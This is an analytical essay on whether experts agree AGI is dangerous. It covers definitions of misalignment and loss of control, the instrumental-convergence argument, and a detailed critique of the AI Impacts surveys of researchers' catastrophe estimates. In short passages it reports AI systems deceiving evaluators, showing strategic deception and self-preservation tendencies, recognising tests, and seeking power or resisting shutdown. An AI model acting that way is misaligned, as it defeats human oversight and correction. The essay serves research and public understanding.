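# Do experts agree that AGI is dangerous, and is safety research keeping pace?

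## What does it mean to say that experts agree AGI is dangerous?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual tasks. Several companies are openly trying to build one. Some of the best-known scientists in the field have warned that it could endanger civilisation, and public debate often reduces their warnings to the claim that experts agree AGI is dangerous, so safety research must keep ahead of the research that makes AI more capable. Yet individual estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe range from 99%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, given by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). The claim that experts agree is hard to check as it stands, because people use it to make claims of very different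 strength about different groups of experts.

### The terms

Researchers define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, lists eight definitions. One requires systems that can do "most economically valuable work"; another requires systems that match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Field's survey set the threshold at being better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The project AI Impacts, which runs the largest surveys of AI researchers, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The choice of definition can shift forecasts by decades. In the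 project's 2023 survey, the median date for HLMI was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour, a similar-sounding milestone, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues also point out that a system narrower than AGI could already be dangerous, for example in cybersecurity, and that a system could meet an economic definition of AGI without the independent pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers.

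*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, describes two ways it can arise. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at getting them right. The system may also draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

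*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Published definitions differ in how alarming they make it:

- The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
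- Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI that operates outside anyone's control, where getting control back would be extremely costly or impossible.
- Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, need only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does.

A researcher may think loss of control is likely in the last sense but very unlikely in the second. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also stresses that loss of control can have causes other than misalignment. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "active" loss of control, where AI systems undermine human oversight, from "passive" loss of control, which can happen when people hand over so many decisions that nobody can check them any more. Misalignment also need not lead to loss of control, since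 safeguards might contain a misaligned system, as Uuk and colleagues note. Someone can therefore expect misaligned AI without expecting a catastrophe.

*Safety research* is work meant to make AI systems reliable, understandable and correctable, or to measure their dangers. *Capabilities research* is work meant to make AI systems do more. Some work does both, since a model that follows instructions better is safer and more useful.

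### The basic argument

The argument that very capable AI could be catastrophic goes roughly like this. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals by hand, and they cannot fully predict what behaviour the training will produce, so the system may end up with a goal nobody intended. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody interferes with it or switches it off, so one that plans well would tend to seek those conditions whatever its goal. Safety researchers call this tendency *instrumental convergence*. If the system could also outwit its overseers, and they had connected it to important systems such as power grids or financial systems, they might find out too late to stop it. Bengio and colleagues reduce the argument to three conditions that must all hold: AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity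 to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities. Some critics say AI never will, and others say monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Five claims

"Experts agree AGI is dangerous" can mean at least five things.

1. The chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe is not negligible.
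2. Reducing that chance should be a global priority.
3. The world needs more AI safety research than it has.
4. AI development should slow down.
5. A catastrophe is more likely than not.

"Catastrophe" also needs defining. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" in these discussions generally covers human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters, uses "global catastrophe" to mean the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

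Claims 1 and 5 are about probability. The other three are about what people ought to do, which a probability alone cannot settle. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 5% accepts claim 1 and rejects claim 5. She also has a strong reason to accept claim 2, because a 5% chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths. But she might reject claim 4 if she thinks a slowdown by careful developers would only let careless ones take the lead. Someone else might think the chance of catastrophe is negligible and still support claim 3, because safety research also makes ordinary products more reliable.

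So the same people's answers can support opposite headlines. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. These views are consistent, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern. The 2023 statement that many prominent AI scientists signed, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, endorses claim 2 but doesn't include a probability or a call for a slowdown.

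### Who counts as an expert

Surveys most often go to authors at the large AI conferences, such as NeurIPS. There are thousands of them, and they know how AI systems work, but most have never worked on catastrophic risk. Staff of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, see new systems and internal data before anyone else, but they have a financial stake in how the public sees those systems. Safety specialists have studied the arguments most closely, though people who already fear AI are presumably more likely to take up the subject. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, are practised at putting numbers on uncertain events but mostly know much less about AI. Economists and other social scientists study how fast institutions adopt a new technology and how they respond when it goes wrong.

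None of these groups has expertise in the whole question. Of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions, capability is mostly a matter for machine-learning researchers and propensity for safety specialists, while deployment conditions depend on markets, law and politics. Estimating the probability of catastrophe means multiplying all three, so anyone who does it is guessing about at least one condition outside their field. Sarma and colleagues see a similar mismatch between expertise in AI and expertise in forecasting, and find no empirical basis for deciding which should count for more.

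The choice of group changes the answer, as Field's results suggest. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

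On average, safety researchers, academics and people in industry all agree that technical researchers should be concerned. All three groups also doubt that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, though safety researchers doubt it far more strongly than the others. Safety researchers reject the claim that the risks are overstated, while academics and people in industry lean towards it. These numbers are rough because only 111 of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and about ten of them were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field belonged to.

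Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and that the least concerned people were the least familiar with such ideas. He takes this as a sign that many experts dismiss an argument they haven't encountered. He may be right, but their skepticism could also explain their unfamiliarity, since a researcher who finds the danger far-fetched has little reason to read about it. If so, safety specialists agree partly because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to become specialists, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who started with no view.

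### When agreement is evidence

Philosophers of science have asked when outsiders should treat a consensus as a sign of knowledge. Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, argues that consensus is neither sufficient nor necessary for presuming knowledge, because other things can explain why people agree. Boaz Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, builds on this and infers that a consensus rests on knowledge only when knowledge explains it better than the alternatives do. The alternatives include luck, as when someone reads the right time off a broken watch, and a bias that misleads everybody. Another is convenience. In a 1956 report for the US National Academy of Sciences, leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses of radiation, partly because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject.

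Miller sets three conditions for ruling out these alternatives. The conditions are matters of degree and do not require unanimity. For example, there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, even though a few scientists deny it.

He calls the first *social calibration*. The people who agree must share standards of evidence and a basic understanding of the subject, or their agreement may be only verbal. His example is the document of the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, which delegates could all accept because each could read terms like "family planning" in their own way. Miller also borrows the philosopher Steve Fuller's idea of an "accidental" consensus, in which individuals reach the same answer separately and for their own reasons. Fuller's standard example is a group of people answering a survey. Opinion polls meet the calibration condition poorly, because pollsters do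 not check that everyone understood the question the same way, and a change of wording can change how many agree. Respondents to surveys about AGI may likewise understand the questions differently, because at least eight definitions of AGI and several of loss of control are in circulation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field may also lack shared standards for what counts as evidence.

The second condition is *apparent consilience of evidence*, which means that the consensus must rest on varied lines of evidence that all seem to support the same conclusion. If a thousand researchers became worried by reading the same book, their agreement would add little to the evidence in the book. For AGI there are at least two lines, theoretical arguments such as instrumental convergence and experiments on existing models, but the experimental evidence is still limited. Uuk and colleagues rated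 19 studies of eight properties that would help an AI system escape control. They found the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of them, including strategic deception and self-preservation. The evidence conflicted on autonomous replication and leaned slightly against situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. No study did well on whether its results would carry over from the laboratory to real use. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so they had no obvious motive to underrate the evidence. However, their review only covers systems up to mid-2025 and is already becoming dated. Bengio and colleagues, with evidence from later that year, report that models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them.

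Miller's last condition is *social diversity*. He imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, backed by several kinds of study, and then the discovery that tobacco companies paid for all of them. The studies still agree, but the funding now explains their agreement better than knowledge does. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Including people with different interests helps only up to a point, because separate influences can happen to favor the same mistake. For about thirty years doctors wrongly agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, which Miller attributes to one researcher's prestige, the accepted physiology of the stomach, and drug companies' sales of antacids. Something similar could happen with AI, because talk of its immense power makes developers' products sound impressive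 and also brings donations to safety groups. But developers also have a commercial reason to play down dangers that invite regulation, so warnings from their own staff deserve some extra weight.

### The comparison with climate science

People who cite the agreement on AGI often have climate science in mind. The consensus that human activity is warming the planet mainly concerns an effect scientists have measured. Separate teams in many countries have collected consistent records from thermometers, satellites, ocean buoys and ice cores, and well-tested physics explains them. This consensus meets Miller's conditions about as well as anything does.

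There is no record of AI catastrophes to study, because none has happened. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that there is no standard method for working out the probability of one, so each estimate is one person's judgment about timelines, technical difficulty and how well governments will cope. Nobody can look up which experts have been right before. Sarma and colleagues add that accurate forecasts of next year's test scores do not guarantee accuracy about an event without precedent. They liken AGI forecasting to the early days of climate projection, when the stakes were high and scientists understood the dynamics poorly. That comparison is fairer than one with today's measured warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change issues statements of expert consensus. Its nearest equivalent in AI is probably the *International AI Safety Report*, which has an advisory panel with nominees from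 over 30 countries and international organisations. But its 2026 edition states that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly".

That kind of disagreement weakens some of the five claims more than others. Claim 5 holds only if the estimates are roughly right, and nobody has shown that they are. Claim 1 requires much less. Calling the risk negligible requires confidence that the worried experts are wrong, and a wide split among informed people is a reason against that confidence. The experimental evidence could also stay weak for years even if the danger is real. Uuk and colleagues point out that a properly realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly, since it could mean giving an AI system a real chance to escape.

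## What chance of catastrophe do AI researchers give?

The best-known figures on what AI researchers expect come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was about 18%. The median for the most general form of the question was 5% in 2023, so the typical estimate doubled in a year, although researchers' opinions changed much less than that suggests.

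### How the survey works

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the newest report from AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. About a tenth, 2,052 people, responded, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

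According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier developers, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and no respondent had seen an AI model from 2025 or 2026 when answering.

Grace explains the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team pays respondents around $50 for a survey that takes about 15 minutes. Before sending it out, the team listened to test respondents explain what they thought each question meant as they worked through the survey.

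The team has more questions than anyone would be willing to answer, so it shows most of them to a random share of the sample, between 5% and 50% for each question. It also writes several versions of some questions and randomly assigns which one a respondent sees, so when two wordings get clearly different answers, the wording is the most likely cause.

Almost all the questions have stayed the same since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). But the team invited only authors from NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022, then added four other venues in 2023, so a change in the answers between 2022 and 2023 could come partly from the new respondents. The 2023 and 2024 rounds are easier to compare because they drew on the same six venues.

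### The questions about catastrophe

AI Impacts asks about the worst outcomes in two ways. In the older question, which goes back to 2016, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. In 2016, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports, the median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. (They add up to only 80% because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.)

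The newer question does not mention HLMI, and the outcome it describes is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It comes in three versions, and each respondent gets one of them:

- In the *general* version, respondents estimate the chance that future advances in AI cause this outcome.
- In the *control* version, they estimate the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it.
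- In the *100-year* version, which AI Impacts added in 2023, they estimate the chance that future advances in AI cause it within the next hundred years.

The table shows how the answers have developed. Portfolio gives no separate 2024 figure for the questions with a dash.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Venues | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | Same six as 2023 |
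| "Extremely bad" effect of HLMI (median) | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version (median) | Not in survey | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, control version (median) | Not in survey | 10% | 10% | – |
| Extinction or disempowerment, 100-year version (median) | Not in survey | Not in survey | 5% | – |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |

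All of these questions cover outcomes besides extinction. A respondent who expects humanity to survive under permanent machine rule should count that outcome in the newer question, and may well count it as "extremely bad" in the older one. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Grace thinks the share may be low, since some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind. A headline such as "researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction" therefore overstates what the respondents said.

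In both 2022 and 2023, the median for the control version was 10%, twice the median for the general version. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way in which advances in AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so that version should have the same probability or a lower one. The groups were random, so the people who saw the control version were presumably no more pessimistic to begin with. More likely, naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to picture. A change of wording can evidently move the median from 5% to 10% without any change in what researchers believe.

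Grace draws a more modest conclusion from the three versions together, which is that researchers as a whole must put the risk over all time at 5% or more. She argues that this follows if a random group of them puts the risk within a hundred years at 5%, because the longer period includes the shorter one. The same reasoning applies to the version about control, because losing control of AI is only one of several possible causes. This seems right, though it gives only a minimum for the typical estimate. The median has been at or above 5% for every version in every round.

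### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Reports of the survey sometimes quote the median and sometimes the mean, which can leave very different impressions. If five researchers put the risk at 0%, 1%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is the middle answer, 10%, while the mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, 18.2%.

Suppose the most worried of the five changes her answer from 60% to 95%. The mean rises to 25.2%, while the median stays at 10%. The least worried researcher can't lower the mean by as much, because he can't answer less than 0%. When most answers are low and a few are very high, the mean is higher than the median.

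In the 2024 round, 1,489 people answered one of three versions of the question, and the mean across all of them was 18.2%, Portfolio reports. The Czech technology site SMARTmania gives the median as 10% in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. A quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, according to figures that the commentator Richard Hanania reproduces in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* The most worried quarter must therefore account for more than half of the mean, because the other respondents would contribute at most 9 of the 18.2 points even if they had all answered as high as these figures allow.

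At least half of the respondents gave 10% or less, so the mean of 18% is not the typical AI researcher's estimate. But someone who trusts all the respondents equally and needs a single probability for planning should use the mean, because the median doesn't reflect how high the upper estimates are.

Most researchers agree on some simple claims about the risk, so Hanania goes too far in concluding from the spread of answers that the field can't agree on anything. Roughly three quarters of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or higher, and 51% put it at 10% or higher. If a 1% chance of losing everything is not negligible, then a large majority thinks the risk is not negligible. Most also reject the view that catastrophe is more likely than not. Only 26% gave an answer of 25% or more, so at most about a quarter gave more than 50%, and probably a good deal fewer did.

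Most researchers who see a serious risk still don't expect AI to turn out badly overall. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found in the 2023 round that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), an earlier survey of 296 NeurIPS and ICML researchers that went back to some of the 2016 respondents, also found optimism about AI's effect on humanity.

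### How much changed between 2023 and 2024

Only the general version of the question allows a direct comparison between the last two rounds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In 2024 the median doubled to 10%, and the mean rose by about an eighth to 18.3%.

The five imaginary researchers show how this can happen. If the middle one had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have halved to 5%, while the mean would have fallen by only one point, to 17.2%. The median can jump in the same way in a real survey because people tend to answer in round numbers, so many say 5% or 10% but few say 7%. The median can be 5% when slightly fewer than half of the respondents answer 10% or more, but it is at least 10% once slightly more than half do.

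The share of respondents who gave a chance of 10% or more is a better guide to how far opinion moved. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 this share ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question. The 51.4% must come from the control version, the only one with a median of 10%. For the general and 100-year versions, the share can't have been above half. About half of the sample got the general version and about a quarter got each of the others, so the overall share in 2023 must have been between 41% and 50%. In 2024 it was 51%. If AI Impacts divided the versions among respondents in similar proportions both times, the share rose by between one and ten percentage points.

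This increase is real but modest, and there may have been none for the control and 100-year versions. Portfolio and SMARTmania report these two only as part of the combined figures, where the mean is almost the same as for the general version. The two must therefore average about 18%, but one could be well above that and the other well below. If only the general version increased, its answers would have caught up with those to the control version, which already had a median of 10% in 2022. That would not show that researchers had become more afraid of losing control.

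Answers vary far more with who is asked than from one year to the next. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a slightly altered form of the general question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people who attend such an event are more likely to be worried already, and partly to changes in the question and the two years of AI progress in between.

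### What worries researchers more

AI Impacts also asks how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Neither extinction nor rogue machines ranks highest. The figures below, from Portfolio, show the share of respondents in 2024 who thought each scenario deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

| Scenario | Share |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
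| AI helps someone manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools such as engineered viruses; authoritarian rulers use AI to control people; inequality grows | 69–72% each |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

46% is a large share for a scenario that has never happened, and it is close to the 51% who gave a 10% or higher chance of extinction or disempowerment. This ranking is therefore weak evidence that researchers care about present harms and dismiss extinction as science fiction, although people who doubt the danger of AGI sometimes cite it for that. Deepfakes already exist, so respondents can worry about them without any theory about future machines. The question also covered only the next thirty years, so someone who thinks an AI disaster, if one ever happens, will probably come in the 22nd century can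 give a high answer to the general extinction question and a low one here.

The ranking shows that few researchers would put catastrophe first among their worries about AI. Portfolio cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. Researchers can have a different main concern and still think the risk of catastrophe is not negligible.

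The list also shows that researchers worry more about misuse than misalignment. In four of the five leading scenarios, people cause the harm by using AI to deceive, attack or control others, and the AI may do exactly what its users want. Research on giving AI systems the right goals would do little to prevent such harm. A researcher who worries mainly about engineered viruses might want different safety research, such as work on how to stop a model from helping people make them.

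### Safety research and the pace of progress

In the 2024 round, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more safety research, the clearest answer on any policy matter. The 2023 result was similar, with 70% saying safety research should have a higher priority, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. Researchers therefore agree much more on the value of safety research than on the size of the risk.

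Part of the reason may be that "safety research" covers a lot. Grace and colleagues describe it as research that aims to minimise the potential risks of AI systems, which can include work on detecting deepfakes as well as work on keeping control of a superhuman machine. Of all respondents, 72% wanted more safety research, but only 46% saw badly set goals in a powerful AI as a substantial concern. If everyone answered both questions, at least a quarter of respondents wanted the research without having that concern. Their support for the research can't count as support for the view that AGI is likely to escape human control. The answers also don't show how much more research respondents want, or what they would give up to pay for it.

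Researchers split almost evenly on the pace of AI progress. AI Impacts asked them which global rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% chose a faster rate, 29% the current rate and 34% a slower one. The Decoder reports that the 2023 answers were nearly the same, with about 35% each for faster and slower and 27% for the current rate.

The share of respondents who wanted much slower progress rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% by the end of 2024. In 2023, about three times as many (15.6%) wanted progress to be much faster. The total share who wanted slower progress hardly changed, so the increase probably came mainly from people who already wanted a slowdown and now wanted a bigger one.

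This split suggests that researchers who think AI is dangerous don't always want its development to slow down. Half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, but only a third would have felt better about slower progress. So at least one in six gave a 10% chance or more without preferring a slower pace, again assuming that everyone answered both questions. Some may think the dangers come from how companies use AI rather than how fast they improve it. Others may expect faster progress to cure diseases or make AI systems easier to supervise. The question also leaves out how anyone would change the pace, so a researcher could prefer slower progress and still oppose a government order to stop training large models.

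Opinion seems to have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is well above the 34% who preferred slower progress in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone can want frontier development to slow down while hoping that the rest of the field speeds up. The size of the change will remain uncertain until two surveys ask the same question of the same kind of sample.

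### When researchers expect it

Researchers' forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive have changed more than the probabilities they give for disaster. In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, 45 years away. The 2022 forecast was almost the same, at 2059, but the date moved to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in 2024, about 18 years after the researchers answered. The four venues added to the survey in 2023 may explain some of that year's change, but the 2024 survey covered the same venues and the date still moved five years earlier.

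Between 2022 and 2023, the expected arrival of HLMI moved twelve years earlier, but the median probabilities of disaster stayed at 5% for the general version of the question and 10% for the control version. An earlier arrival leaves less time to solve safety problems, which could make disaster more likely. Either most researchers don't think the risk depends much on how soon HLMI arrives, or they answer the two questions separately. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since respondents have only 15 minutes for the whole survey.

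The risk also depends on what happens after HLMI arrives. If machines then improve themselves very quickly, people will have little time to notice and correct a mistake. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2016 respondents gave a median chance of 20% that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and 80% that it would do so within thirty years. AI Impacts also asked them about the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that can do AI research produce better systems, which do the research faster still. Of the respondents, 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Those answers are a decade old, from a time when AI systems could not write useful software or do AI research.

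Even the 2042 date depends heavily on the wording. AI Impacts also asked in 2024 when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than for HLMI. The two dates seem hard to reconcile, since jobs consist of tasks and HLMI can by definition do every task. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and in the form of the questions may explain part of it. The gap has shrunk from 105 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023, but anyone planning safety research in 2026 would still have 16 years on one forecast and 72 on the other.

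## Can the surveys of AI researchers be trusted?

Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 answered, so the 51% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment were about one in twenty of those invited. Critics doubt that the respondents are representative of the rest. Some also think the questions push people towards alarming answers, or that the answers are little more than guesses. AI Impacts has replied, mostly with data from the 2023 round, and makes a good case that many AI researchers really hold these views. Its replies do much less to show that the views are accurate.

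### What a low response rate leaves open

In 2023, AI Impacts got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%. In 2024 the rate fell to about 10%. Grace replies that such rates are ordinary. She cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. She is probably right that the rates are ordinary, but the results can still be misleading because the people who answer may hold different views from those who don't, a problem called non-response bias.

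The bias from non-response could be large. Let *r* be the share of invited researchers who answer, and *p* the share of those respondents who give a chance of at least 10%. If none of the people who did not answer would give 10% or more, the true share among all invited researchers is *rp*. If all of them would, it is *rp* + (1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.10 and *p* = 0.51, the true share could be anywhere from 5.1% to 95.1%.

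So without any assumptions about the people who did not answer, the true share could be anything from 5% to 95%. If AI Impacts invited ten times as many people and a tenth of them answered, the range would be no narrower.

Both ends of the range are very unlikely, though, since they require 90% of the researchers to be on the same side of the question. In an online discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked a critic how large she thought the non-response bias might be. That is a more useful question, and one way to approach it is to test different assumptions about how much more likely worried researchers were to answer. If researchers who would give at least 10% were twice as likely to answer as the others, the sample would contain twice as many of them as it should, relative to the others. Out of every 100 respondents, 51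 gave at least 10%. Halving that number leaves 25.5 against 49 others, or 34% of the corrected total. The table gives the result for other ratios.

| How likely worried researchers were to answer, compared with the others | Share of all invited researchers who would give at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 26% |
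| Nine times as likely | 10% |

The last row would mean that about half of all worried researchers answered and only about one in twenty of the rest.

The median of 10% is very sensitive to who answered the survey. Only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so if researchers who gave such answers were even 5% likelier to respond than the others, the median for all invited researchers would be below 10%. The finding that most researchers put the risk at 1% or more is much less sensitive. About three quarters of respondents did so, and even if researchers with that view were three times as likely to respond as the others, about half of all invited researchers would still hold it.

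### Did worried researchers answer more often?

AI Impacts has several reasons to think the bias is small. One is that the invitation doesn't mention risk, so most people can't tell the survey covers extinction until they open it. They can then look at up to three pages before they have to answer anything, and only the third mentions extinction. In 2023, about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of those who answered put the risk at 10% or higher. Even if everyone who left would have put it below 10%, counting them would have lowered that share by only six to eight percentage points.

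Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Grace finds that the medians would still have been 5% in the worst case, where the least worried 5% quit before the end and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the last extinction question. She also argues that if the subject had put many people off taking the survey, more would have quit when they reached it. That argument seems weaker, since someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey that pays $50 has a good reason to finish it whatever they think of the questions.

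Some people can guess a survey's subject from who sends it. In 2022 Grace varied the logos and affiliations in the invitation, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI. The response rate hardly changed with the logos, but she changed other things at the same time and doesn't present this as a careful experiment.

Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. A handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been "a particular interest" of theirs, and she takes this as a rough upper limit on the share of safety researchers. She then looks only at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject, which at most meant that it had come up in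 conversation a few times. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

This comparison is AI Impacts' best evidence. Someone who has barely thought about a subject is unlikely to join a survey to raise the alarm about it, so committed safety researchers can't be the reason the 2023 median was 5%. But the comparison leaves some room for bias. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, two groups can share a median of 5% even if 30% of one and 49% of the other gave 10% or more. A few very worried people could also have raised the mean a lot. And a researcher who has never studied the arguments may still feel uneasy about AI and so be a little more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about its future.

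Other differences between respondents and non-respondents bias the results in different directions. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers invited. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower participation makes the survey slightly understate researchers' concern. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that people with full inboxes may be missing, which would make the sample more junior.

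Respondents also gave far lower probabilities than the self-selected Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Together, these results make it hard to believe that worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, and even twice seems a lot. If they were less than twice as likely, between a third and a half of the invited researchers would have given 10% or more in 2024, assuming the bias doesn't run the other way. There is a better way to test for this bias. The critic in the online discussion suggested inviting a random sample of about 4,000 people and paying them $100 each, which could cost less and bring a higher response rate. AI Impacts says it could pay some respondents much more than $50 and check whether their answers differ.

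### Do the questions lead people towards alarm?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a 2023 invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that once people assume this, almost any answer can support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

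Grace replies that at least one survey should find out whether researchers think existential risk is a concern. She also points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

Dietterich is right that the older question, about how good or bad the long-run effects of HLMI would be, assumes that someone will build it. But the newer question, about extinction or disempowerment, doesn't assume this, so a researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer 0%. Both questions had a median of 5% in 2023, so the assumption probably didn't produce the result.

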